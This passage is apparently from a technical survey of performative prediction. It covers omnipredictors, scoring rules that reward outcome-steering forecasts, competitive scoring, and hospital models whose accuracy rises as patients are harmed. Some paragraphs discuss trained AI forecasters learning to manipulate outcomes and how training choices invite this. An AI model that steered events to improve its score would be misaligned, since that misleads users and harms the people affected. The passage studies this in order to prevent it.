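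Performative decision OI also lets the lender simulate a derived rule before using it and estimate its loss to within ε. The lender can do this for several objectives and compare their consequences before committing to one.

Perdomo points out that these conditions lead to optimality, not just the stability of calibrated forecasts, because they compare the model with the outcomes that each rule would cause if someone used it. The calibration results allow outcomes and forecasts to take any value in a range, so they cover some cases that Kim and Perdomo's results don't. We can get back to a finite list of decisions by dividing the range of forecasts into intervals and attaching a decision to each.

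### POI-Boost

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm for finding such a model, POI-Boost, follows the same pattern of auditing and correcting as the method for ordinary outcome indistinguishability. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and ℓmax.

1. Start with p(x, d) = 0.5 for every case and every decision.
2. Search for a loss and a rule h for which M(h) and R(h) differ by at least ε. The rule may be a benchmark rule or the rule that the current model implies for that loss. If there is no such pair, stop.
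3. Let g = M(h) − R(h), and let Δ(x) = ℓ(x, h(x), 1) − ℓ(x, h(x), 0), which is the extra loss if the event happens.
4. For every case x, replace p(x, h(x)) by p(x, h(x)) − ηΔ(x), where η = ε·sign(g)/ℓmax². Move any result below 0 up to 0, and any result above 1 down to 1. Leave the probabilities for other decisions as they are, and go back to step 2.

For example, if the model overestimates a rule's loss and the event is costly, the correction lowers the predicted probability of the event after that rule's decisions. The paper mistakenly gives the step size as −ε·sign(g)/ℓmax, and the thesis repeats the error. The minus sign would push the model further from the truth, and the proof needs ℓmax² in the denominator.

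The search requires an estimate of R(h) for rules that nobody has used. Kim and Perdomo get this estimate from cases that received randomly chosen decisions. The resulting model combines the losses and rules that failed an audit, so its size depends on them and not on how complicated p* is.

To show that the algorithm stops, Kim and Perdomo track the total squared distance between the model and the truth,

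Φ = E[the sum over all decisions d of (p(x, d) − p*(x, d))²].

Nobody can compute Φ, because p* is unknown, but the proof needs only that it falls in every round. As with ordinary outcome indistinguishability, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the outcome cancels, which leaves

g = E[Δ(x)(p(x, h(x)) − p*(x, h(x)))].

Subtracting ηΔ(x) from p(x, h(x)) changes Φ by

−2ηg + η²E[Δ(x)²].

Moving probabilities back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to the truth. Since |g| is at least ε and Δ(x)² is at most ℓmax², the change is at most

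−2ε²/ℓmax² + ε²/ℓmax² = −ε²/ℓmax².

Φ lies between 0 and the number of decisions, because each squared difference is between 0 and 1. The algorithm therefore makes at most |decisions|·ℓmax²/ε² corrections. The actual maximum is at most a quarter of that, because the starting value of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the truth.

The benchmark rules stay fixed, but the derived rules may change whenever the model does, so each audit has to check the new ones. This doesn't affect the bound, because Φ falls by at least the same amount whichever kind of rule fails.

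With ε set to 0.2, the general bound allows 50 corrections, but the lender example needs only two. The benchmark rules are to use every customer's preferred method and to use the opposite method. The starting model predicts a loss of 0.5 for both rules under both objectives. The real losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so both predictions are off by 0.3 and fail the audit. One correction raises the renewal probability for preferred methods from 0.5 to 0.7, and the other lowers it for opposite methods from 0.5 to 0.3. The algorithm then stops because the remaining gaps are 0.1, which is within ε.

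The final model is inaccurate, since the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but the rules derived from it are the best possible for both managers. If the only benchmark rules were to phone everyone and to write to everyone, the algorithm would stop immediately with a prediction of 0.5 everywhere, as long as ties again go to phoning. That model would still count as a performative omnipredictor, because neither benchmark rule achieves a loss below 0.5. So the guarantee is weak unless the benchmark class contains some good rules.

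### Losses that nobody listed before training

Anyone can compute a derived rule for any loss, but the guarantee covers only losses in the class the developer used for the audits, which limits how freely one can choose the objective afterwards. Kim and Perdomo reduce this problem for losses that depend only on the decision and the outcome, as both managers' losses do.

For performative OI, the model then only has to satisfy a version of multiaccuracy. For every benchmark rule h and every decision d, it requires

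|E[(p(x, d) − p*(x, d))·1{h(x) = d}]| ≤ ε,

where 1{h(x) = d} is 1 if h chooses d for the case and 0 otherwise. In words, the model's average probability has to be about right for the cases to which each rule assigns each decision. No loss appears in this condition.

To see why it is enough, let the loss ℓ(d, y) take values between 0 and 1. The difference between the predicted and real losses of h is the sum, over all decisions d, of (ℓ(d, 1) − ℓ(d, 0)) times the expectation above. Each term is at most ε in size, so the difference is at most ε times the number of decisions. The paper states the bound as 2ε, which matches this one when there are two decisions.

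The model that reversed how the lender's customers respond passes this test for two rules, phoning everyone and writing to everyone, so multiaccuracy doesn't remove the need for performative decision OI. Kim and Perdomo show that a further condition, decision calibration, guarantees performative decision OI for the same large class of losses, although auditing for it may take much more computation.

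### When the mix of cases changes

People may also use a model on a population with a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on. Statisticians met this problem when estimating an average outcome in a population they had not sampled. They usually give more weight to the kinds of people who are more common there, but this requires data about the new population. *HappyMap* (2023) describes an earlier result by Kim and colleagues that a suitable multicalibrated predictor, or even a multiaccurate one, gives estimates about as good as those from the best set of weights in a chosen class. Kim and colleagues called this property universal adaptability.

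Kim and Perdomo extend it to decisions. Let ω(x) be the frequency of case x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. If half the lender's customers preferred phone calls during training and 80% do so later, ω is 1.6 for those customers and 0.4 for the others. The expected loss in the new population equals the expected value of ω(x)·ℓ in the old one. The developer can therefore choose a collection of possible weights, add every weighted loss to the class of losses, and train as before. Multiplying all the losses for a customer by the same positive number doesn't change which decision is best for that customer, so the derived rule stays the same. The lender can keep using it without knowing the new mix. The guarantee also holds for any mixture of the populations that the developer allowed for.

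This protects against changes unrelated to the decisions, but only if each kind of customer still responds as before. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the idea to estimating treatment effects in populations that differ in unknown ways from the original one. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) contains a theorem on how far a predictor multicalibrated on one population remains multicalibrated on another.

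### One model of the bank, several objectives

The bank with two accurate forecasts fits this framework, although Kim and Perdomo don't discuss it. Let the available decisions be to publish 0.30 or to publish 0.98. A perfect model of this bank consists of two numbers: the bank fails with probability 0.30 after the lower forecast and 0.98 after the higher one. Here is what follows from these two numbers for five different losses, where d is the published forecast and y is 1 if the bank fails:

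| Loss | Expected loss after 0.30 | Expected loss after 0.98 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (d − y)² | 0.21 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |
| Failures, y | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| (d − y)² + 0.2y | 0.27 | 0.2156 | 0.98 |
| (d − y)² + 0.4y | 0.33 | 0.4116 | 0.30 |
| Survivals, 1 − y | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Under squared error, the best decision is to publish a forecast that causes a run, as it was for a learner that minimizes performative risk. Under a loss that counts failures, the best decision is to publish 0.30. Switching between these losses requires no retraining. If a regulator starts with a penalty of 0.2 for each failure and sees that the resulting forecast ruins the bank, they can raise the penalty to 0.4 and redo two lines of arithmetic.

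Adding such a penalty had no effect on ordinary retraining. It works here because the model also includes the probability that a bank fails after the other forecast is published. But to learn that probability, the developer needs outcomes from banks for which the other forecast was published.

An imperfect model can still lead to the right choice. If it predicts the loss after each forecast to within ε, the loss after the forecast it selects is at most 2ε higher than after the other. When the loss counts failures, the two forecasts differ by 0.68, so any ε below 0.34 guarantees the right choice. Under squared error they differ by about 0.19, so ε has to be below about 0.095. Near a penalty of 0.28, the two forecasts have almost the same total loss but very different numbers of failures, and a small error in the model can change which one is selected.

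The best forecast can differ between kinds of bank. Suppose some banks have fully insured depositors who never run, so these banks fail with probability 0.30 whatever the forecast. Publishing 0.98 for one of them has an expected squared error of 0.21 + (0.30 − 0.98)², or about 0.67. The derived rule for squared error therefore publishes 0.30 for the insured banks and 0.98 for the others, which causes a run at every bank where one is possible. If the objective adds a penalty of 0.4 for each failure, the derived rule publishes 0.30 for every bank.

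The list of decisions matters as well as the loss. Both forecasts on the list above are accurate for the original bank. But if the list also included 0.10, the bank would fail with probability 0.30 after that forecast too, so a loss that counts only failures would not distinguish the false 0.10 from the accurate 0.30. Adding any amount of squared error to the loss would break the tie in favour of 0.30.

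The last row of the table is for someone who has bet on the bank's failure, so their loss is 1 − y. Using the same two numbers from the model, a regulator would publish 0.30 and this person would publish 0.98.

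## Whether these guarantees avoid rewarding manipulative forecasts

The regulator's forecast of 0.30 and the bettor's forecast of 0.98 would both come true, so checking forecasts against outcomes does not rule out manipulation. There are two separate faults here, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

One fault is a profitable misreport, meaning a false forecast that has a lower expected loss than an accurate one because it moves the outcome. Suppose that after a forecaster publishes p, an event happens with probability

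r(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The only self-fulfilling forecast is 1/3. The expected squared error of a forecast p is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p², which simplifies here to

0.2 + 0.2p².

Expected squared error is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who minimizes it announces that the event can't happen. The event then happens a fifth of the time. Being wrong by 20 points adds 0.04 to the loss, but the announcement lowers the event's probability from 1/3 to 0.2, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the loss by about 0.06.

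The other fault is a manipulative fixed point, an accurate forecast that the forecaster prefers to other accurate forecasts because of its effect on the outcome. This example has only one accurate forecast, so the problem can't arise here. It does arise for the bank, where squared error is lower for a forecast of 0.98 than for one of 0.30.

### How false the best forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that profitable misreports are the normal case. Their argument uses a known description of proper losses. Let H(q) be the expected loss of an accurate forecast when the event has probability q. For squared error, H(q) = q(1 − q). If the loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability has the lowest expected loss, H curves downwards everywhere. The expected loss of reporting p when the true probability is q is then the height, at q, of the straight line that touches H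 at p:

H(p) + H′(p)(q − p).

If the report affects the event, q becomes r(p), and the slope of the expected loss as p changes is

H″(p)(r(p) − p) + r′(p)H′(p).

At an accurate forecast the first term is zero. The second is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the outcome, or if p maximizes H, which for squared error happens at 0.5. Otherwise the forecaster can lower the expected loss by moving the forecast slightly away from the accurate value. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a response drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and best.

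Switching to another proper loss doesn't remove the problem. For any strictly proper loss and any forecast p* between 0 and 1, they construct a response for which p* is the only accurate forecast and some false forecast does better. The response to a forecast p is (1 − α)p + αp*. If α were zero, every forecast would come true, and some p′ would have a lower H than p*. With a very small positive α, p′ is slightly false, but its loss hardly changes, so it still beats p*.

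The same slope formula limits how false the best forecast can be. Setting it to zero gives

p − r(p) = r′(p)H′(p)/H″(p),

which for squared error equals r′(p)(p − 0.5). If the slope of r is never larger than L in size, the best forecast is wrong by at most L/2. In the example L is 0.4, so the limit is 0.2, and the forecast of 0 reaches it. Logarithmic loss does better, with a limit of about 0.22L. Its best forecast in the example is about 0.18, after which the event has probability 0.27.

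Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 randomly generated linear responses. Under squared error, the best forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, and for a quarter of the responses the distance was above 0.138. The general limit was usually loose in these simulations. The accurate forecast's distance from even odds mattered somewhat more than how strongly forecasts affected outcomes.

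### Changing the loss

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed loss can make the best forecast as accurate as one likes. The bound on the forecast's error depends on the ratio H′/H″, which is 1/K everywhere for H(p) = −e^(Kp), so the best forecast is wrong by at most L/K. With K = 40, the best forecast in the example is 0.35, and the event then has probability 0.34.

The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. Under this loss, the penalty for a given misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. With K = 40, the penalty at 3/4 is almost half a billion times the penalty at 1/4. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where errors are heavily penalized, and nobody would pay a human expert millions in one case and cents in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper loss with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.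 For three outcomes, no proper loss gives the guarantee. Whatever the loss, some weak responses lead to a best forecast whose error is roughly proportional to L.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives an earlier proof that proper losses can reward manipulation. It also gives a simple class of scoring rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits.

A different repair is to stop charging forecasters for the unpredictability of the outcome. Of the two terms in the expected squared error, (r − p)² and r(1 − r), only the first measures falsehood. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring forecasters on an estimate of that term alone. If the forecaster publishes p for n similar cases, at least two, and the event happens in a fraction v of them, the charge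 is

(v − p)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1).

The penalty's expected value is exactly (r − p)², however small n is. For example, a forecaster who announces 0 for two cases receives a penalty of 1 if the event happens in both and 0 otherwise. The event has probability 0.2 after that announcement, so the expected penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. A forecaster who announces 1/3 has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by misreporting.

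This method works with three or more outcomes because it is not a scoring rule for a single outcome, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. But it needs several cases that respond to the same forecast in the same way, and a forecaster of one presidential election has only one case.

### Which accurate forecast the loss prefers

An accurate forecast p has an expected loss of H(p). Since H is strictly concave, the forecast with the lowest expected loss in any set of accurate forecasts is either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper loss and extend it to forecasts over many outcomes.

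Their own bank-run example has accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so no proper loss can make 0.6 the best of the three. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected loss of 0.09, although the bank is fairly safe under the first and likely to fail under the second. A forecaster who is free to misreport does better than either by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054. That forecaster both pushes the bank towards failure and exaggerates the danger.

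The exponential loss also favours one accurate forecast over the others, the highest when H(p) = −e^(Kp) and the lowest when H(p) = −e^(−Kp). A developer who knew in advance that low forecasts were the harmless ones could use the second version. For the bank, where 0.30 and 0.98 are the accurate forecasts, that would make 0.30 the best of all forecasts. Under the penalty proposed by Boeken and colleagues, 0.30 and 0.98 both receive a penalty of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer or avoid the bank run.

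### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes removing the incentive to manipulate by making two or more forecasters compete. It covers conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might respond.

Conditional forecasts can be accurate when no single forecast can. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half, and a large outbreak occurs if and only if there is no distancing. No single forecast is accurate, but the conditional forecast "a large outbreak without distancing, a small one with it" is accurate whatever the officials do.

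The drawback is that a forecaster may lie about the option nobody takes, since that forecast is never tested. In an example Hudson repeats from Othman and Sandholm, a manager must choose between two plans, which would succeed with probability 0.50 and 0.25, and picks the one the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster gets the manager to choose the better plan and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who rates the better plan at 0.20 and the worse one honestly at 0.25 gets the manager to choose the worse one. The expected error then falls to about 0.19, because the worse plan's outcome is easier to predict.

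Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both avoid rewarding manipulative forecasts and let the manager always choose the best plan. Boeken and colleagues proved that if forecasts can affect the choice in arbitrary ways, an ordinary proper score can reward a false forecast even about the option people choose.

Under Hudson's rule, each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose Ann and Ben both know the true probabilities, and the manager judges each plan by the more favourable of their two forecasts. If both rate the better plan at 0.20, the manager chooses the worse plan and neither outscores the other. But if Ben instead reports the true probability, the manager chooses the better plan. Ben's expected squared error is then 0.25 and Ann's is 0.34, so Ben gains 0.09 and Ann loses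 the same amount.

Exaggerating doesn't help Ann either. If she rates the worse plan at 0.90, the manager chooses it, and Ben, who reported 0.25, gains about 0.42. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing their own report, the manager takes the best action and all forecasters report its true probabilities. Forecasters no longer benefit from changing which plan the manager chooses, because an easier prediction problem raises all their scores equally and the increases cancel out.

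Forecasts about the rejected plan may still be somewhat false. If the manager instead always chose a plan on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, honesty would be the only equilibrium for every plan. But even slight errors by the forecasters could then lead the manager to choose a terrible plan. In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained on the competitive score did not learn to manipulate, even in environments that rewarded manipulation. The same training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than removing the reward for manipulation did.

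The same subtraction works for a single public forecast. Ann publishes p, and Ben sees it before writing down a sealed forecast. Ben's best forecast is r(p), which has an expected squared error of r(1 − r). Subtracting this from Ann's expected error leaves (r − p)², the same quantity that Boeken and colleagues estimate from repeated cases. Ann's best forecast in the opening example is then 1/3, and in the bank example she is indifferent between 0.30 and 0.98.

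All this requires a well-informed rival. If Ben knows nothing and always writes 0.5, his squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant doesn't change Ann's incentives, so she announces 0 again. Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption when people most want a forecaster's help.

### What calibration tests rule out

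Performative calibration rules out misreports that lower the forecaster's loss, except those small enough to fall within the tolerance of the tests. The simplest test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. In the opening example, with a tolerance of 0.05, announcing 0 fails this test because the gap is 0.2, but constant forecasts between 0.25 and about 0.42 pass. A forecaster who minimized squared error subject to that test would publish 0.25, and the event would happen 30% of the time. The amount by which a forecaster can shade the forecast shrinks in proportion to the tolerance.

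The protection doesn't depend on the forecaster's motives, because anyone can compare the published forecasts with what followed. This matters for trained systems, whose aims may not match their training. Hudson lists several ways a system might manipulate outcomes even though nobody trained it to. It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many competing models scored highest. A system trained only on historical data might start to manipulate once it can affect events.

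The tests do not rank fixed points, so an algorithm designed only to pass the tests does not favor 0.98 over 0.30. If it publishes 0.98, this is not a manipulative fixed point in the sense above, but the bank still fails. A forecaster who wants the bank to fail can publish 0.98 and still pass every test.

Some ordinary training methods share this neutrality, because each update treats the latest outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on observed outcomes leads to an accurate forecast. As with retraining, the starting point determines which accurate forecast it reaches. They also compare the forecaster with rivals who know the probability that each published forecast brought about, but not the outcome. They prove that if this probability varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster's average regret relative to these rivals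 shrinks to zero if and only if its average forecasting error does.

Small changes in training can bring back the incentive to steer. If a developer uses policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts forecasts according to the total score they lead to, the system is rewarded for moving the outcome as well as describing it. The same can happen if the developer tries many training set-ups and keeps the one with the best cumulative score, even if each set-up uses ordinary gradient descent. In either case the system might learn to announce 0 in the opening example. A developer who tested the forecasts against later outcomes would notice this misreport, but not a preference for some accurate forecasts over others.

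### What an omnipredictor inherits from its loss

A performative omnipredictor gives near-best decisions for whichever loss its user chooses, including losses that reward misreporting. Suppose the available forecasts in the opening example are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A perfect model gives the event's probability after each forecast is published as 0.2, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.6, respectively. The rule derived from this model publishes 0 under squared error. It also publishes 0 under a loss that only counts events, because that forecast makes the event least likely.

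Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that a squared-error rule prioritizes accuracy regardless of the quality of the outcomes. In this example, the rule doesn't secure accuracy either. A perfect model of the response doesn't prevent the misreport, because the user relies on that model to find it.

Anyone who can inspect the model can easily see the misreport, because the model gives the event probability 0.2 after a published forecast of 0. If a forecaster publishes only the 0, outsiders have to wait for enough outcomes to notice. An auditor could also run the model under several losses to see which ones lead to the forecasts the user has been publishing.

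The model is a set of conditional forecasts, so whoever supplies it might lie about decisions that nobody makes, as in the example of the two plans. Kim and Perdomo's method prevents this by training on cases where the decision was chosen at random, so every decision on the list gets tried and errors about any of them count. Hudson objects in general to randomizing over all actions, because a person often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. In the bank example, the developer would have to publish 0.98 for some banks, and most of those banks would fail.

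### A calibrated forecaster with almost the worst possible loss

Perdomo argues that calibrated forecasts may be undesirable even when accuracy is the only criterion. In Theorem 5.1 there are no features, and the event happens with probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast is accurate, because each is wrong by 0.01. Now let the forecaster choose with equal probability between 0.5 and 0.5 + α, where α is a very small positive number. The lower forecast is too low by 0.01 and the upper one is too high by the same amount. On a test c, the average error is therefore

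0.005(c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

If c is continuous, this shrinks to zero as α does. The forecaster is then nearly calibrated, but the event is close to a coin flip and the expected squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0 would have an expected squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. Always announcing 1 would give the same expected error, with the event happening 99% of the time. The largest expected error for any constant forecast is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51, so the nearly calibrated forecaster does almost as badly as a constant forecaster can.

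Perdomo describes the predictor in the introduction as passing all bounded tests, but the formal theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. A discontinuous test that returns 1 when p is exactly 0.5, and 0 otherwise, detects an error of 0.005. The proof also relies on choosing α after the test, an approach that extends to any finite list of tests. If α is fixed first, a continuous test that drops steeply from 1 to −1 between 0.5 and 0.5 + α detects an error of 0.01.

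The effect of the tests also depends on their tolerance. Every forecast in this example is wrong by exactly 0.01, so at a tolerance of 0.01 every predictor passes every test with values between −1 and 1, including the predictor that always announces 0. A developer could require the tests at that tolerance and still minimize squared error. The tests push forecasts towards one half only if the developer requires a tolerance below 0.01, which no single forecast can meet.

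Perdomo reads the theorem as showing a failure to use influence well. On this reading, a good predictor must steer the data, and a forecaster who leaves the event at even odds when it could have been almost perfectly predictable has done a poor job. Kehrenberg and colleagues take a similar view in their survey, describing the performatively optimal model as typically more desirable than a stable one because its risk is lower.

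On the opposite reading of the same numbers, the calibrated forecaster is right not to push an event to near certainty just to make it easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues call an incentive to make outcomes less uncertain undesirable, even when the forecasts are otherwise approximately accurate. Suppose the event is a war. Announcing 0 almost prevents it, announcing 1 almost guarantees it, and both forecasts have exactly the same squared error. If a forecaster considers only that error, its choice between peace and war might depend on how the software breaks ties.

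I give more weight to the second reading when squared error is the only objective. In this example people do almost exactly what the forecast predicts, so the forecaster nearly controls the event. Accuracy hardly distinguishes one forecast from another, so the choice between them should depend on whether the event is desirable. If the event is a pupil's graduation, announcing 1 leads to a 99% graduation rate with an error of one percentage point, and few people would object. But the reason to announce 1 is that graduating is good for the pupil, and squared error doesn't measure that benefit. The example supports steering towards outcomes that someone has chosen, which requires a loss such as 1 − y.

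### Rules for choosing among accurate forecasts

To choose between 0.30 and 0.98 for the bank, a developer has to add something to accuracy. One option is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes and, to a smaller extent, for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works for conditional forecasts when the user takes whichever action the forecasts make look best. The forecaster's score is

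the user's utility + Δ × a proper score,

where both parts lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. In the example of the two plans, let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The gap is then 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With a proper score of 1 minus the squared error, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Lying to get the worse plan chosen earns about 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The accuracy term is too small to make a worse plan attractive, but it makes a false forecast about the chosen plan costly.

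The order of priority matters when the decision is itself a published forecast. If outcomes come first, a forecaster in the opening example announces 0 whenever the event is bad, because doing so lowers the event's probability from 1/3 to 0.2. A developer who doesn't want false forecasts can reverse the order using a model of the response. They first keep only the forecasts that the model predicts will come true, within some tolerance, and then pick the one with the best outcomes. This table compares the results of several objectives, with K = 40 for the exponential losses.

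| What the forecaster minimizes | Forecast when r(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p | Forecast for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.98 |
| Exponential loss, H(p) = −e^(Kp) | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Exponential loss, H(p) = −e^(−Kp) | About 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Falsehood alone, (r − p)² | 1/3 | 0.30 or 0.98 |
| Number of events | 0 | Anything below 0.5 |
| Number of events, among accurate forecasts only | 1/3 | 0.30 |

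The objective in the last row avoids both false forecasts and the avoidable run. Using it requires a model that is right about each forecast on the list, including those not yet published. Performative OI provides this on average over the population if the benchmark rules include publishing each forecast for everyone and the losses include the number of events. If no forecast is accurate, as with the bank that the government rescues, the developer must accept a larger tolerance or publish nothing.

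Someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. The person who bet against the bank could use the same procedure, count survivals instead of failures, and publish 0.98. Methods that reward forecasters for the user's utility require that utility to be specified, which Hudson regards as a serious weakness. People often can't write their utility down, and asking them afterwards how satisfied they are doesn't work if the outcome has changed their preferences or their ability to report them honestly.

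A developer who wants to avoid ranking outcomes could choose the accurate forecast closest to what would have happened if nobody had published anything. If depositors who hear no forecast leave their money in the bank, this rule selects 0.30. Oesterheld and colleagues mention related proposals in which an AI system predicts what would happen in a world that its forecast cannot influence. Such a rule needs data on cases without a published forecast, and it treats the outcome without a forecast as the right one. That is reasonable for a sound bank, but a school district predicts which pupils will drop out in order to change what would otherwise happen.

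## What hospitals and schools show about accuracy after deployment

After a hospital or school district deploys a predictive model, people often judge it by how accurate its forecasts are. Work on hospitals shows that accuracy can improve because the model has harmed patients. A study of Wisconsin's schools shows how hard it is to tell whether an accurate model has helped anyone.

### Withholding treatment from the wrong patients

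van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse a hospital that uses forecasts to decide whom to treat. Each patient has one yes-or-no feature X, and the outcome Y is also yes or no. Until now the hospital has treated everyone or no one. It fits a model f to past patients, and from then on treats a patient only if f(X), the predicted probability that Y = 1, is above a threshold λ.

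Accuracy here means the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a random patient with Y = 1 than to a random patient with Y = 0, counting ties as half. A model is harmful if some group of patients does worse after deployment than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is the same or higher. This sense of "self-fulfilling" is weaker than the one used so far, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients.

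The main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The example specifies only the direction of these effects, so the numbers here are illustrative. There are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones.

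| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learns to forecast 0.70 and 0.50. The hospital then applies a threshold of 0.6 and stops treating fast-growing tumours, and 20 more patients die within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model makes only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the higher forecast and the share of non-survivors given the lower one. Before deployment these shares are 70/120 and 50/80, so the AUC is about 0.60. Afterwards both are 70/100, and the AUC is 0.70. The model ranks patients better because fewer patients in the group with the worse prospects now survive.

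At first, a calibration test would detect a problem, because the model forecasts 0.50 for a group in which 30% survive. The average forecast is also too high, by 0.10. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 0.30. This is still below the threshold, so the hospital treats the same patients as before. The forecasts now pass every test based on tumour type and forecast, and expected squared loss has fallen from 0.23 to 0.21, but there are still 20 additional deaths.

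The hospital also could not solve this by choosing the accurate forecast with the best outcome. For fast-growing tumours, any forecast up to 0.6 leads to 30% survival and any higher one leads to 50%, so 0.30 is the only accurate forecast. The fault is in the rule that turns forecasts into treatment, because these patients would be treated only if the forecaster exaggerated their chances.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could keep the forecast for fast-growing tumours near 0.50 instead of letting it fall to 0.30. But 0.50 is also below the threshold, so these patients would still go untreated.

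### When a rising AUC is bad news

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the probability that Y = 1 in either group. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the new rule treats one group and not the other. Since the hospital treats the group with the higher forecast, there are two possibilities. If it used to treat everyone, the group with the lower forecast loses a treatment that may have helped it. If it used to treat no one, the group with the higher forecast gains one. In both cases the difference between the groups grows or stays the same.

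Whether a change in the AUC is good news depends on the earlier policy and on whether Y = 1 is something to hope for, such as survival, or something to prevent, such as a heart attack:

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
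| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row covers a new programme that gives a drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. Suppose the drug cuts their risk from 30% to 15%, while an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%. The model's AUC then falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor accuracy would end a programme that works.

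These results don't depend on the model's AUC on past patients, so excellent performance in a validation study does not rule out harm. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

The decision rule is realistic, since doctors treating small cell lung cancer use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Survival among stem-cell transplant recipients might then worsen because they would be denied a treatment that could save them. If the technology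 later improved enough to help them, the hospital might not notice.

### Calibrated before and after deployment

Calibration is stricter than a good ranking, and one might hope that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is safe. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has not changed anyone's chances. Because the two groups get different forecasts, calibration on past patients means that f(x) equals the old probability of the outcome in each group. Calibration after deployment means that f(x) also equals the new probability, so the two must be the same. The difference between them is

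(new treatment − old treatment) × (effect of treatment in that group),

where treatment is 1 if the hospital treats the group and 0 if it doesn't. The product is zero only if the treatment stayed the same or has no effect on the outcome.

Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is too strong when a treatment has drawbacks that Y doesn't measure. If the hospital had given radiotherapy only to patients with the higher predicted risk of death, those with fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided side effects from a treatment that didn't help them.

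The theorem also depends on having only two kinds of patient. With more, two groups might receive the same forecast, and deployment could help one and harm the other while the forecast stayed calibrated overall. Checking multicalibration across the two groups would reveal the change.

A useful model can still be performatively calibrated, because that condition ignores outcomes from before deployment. Suppose a district tutors every pupil with a forecast below 90%, and this raises their chance of graduating from 60% to 85%. A forecast of 85% is then accurate, although it would have been wrong for similar pupils in earlier years. The retrained forecast of 30% for fast-growing tumours is also accurate after deployment. A test that only compares forecasts with outcomes passes both models, even though the school model accompanies a large benefit and the tumour model a large harm.

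### Wisconsin's early warning system

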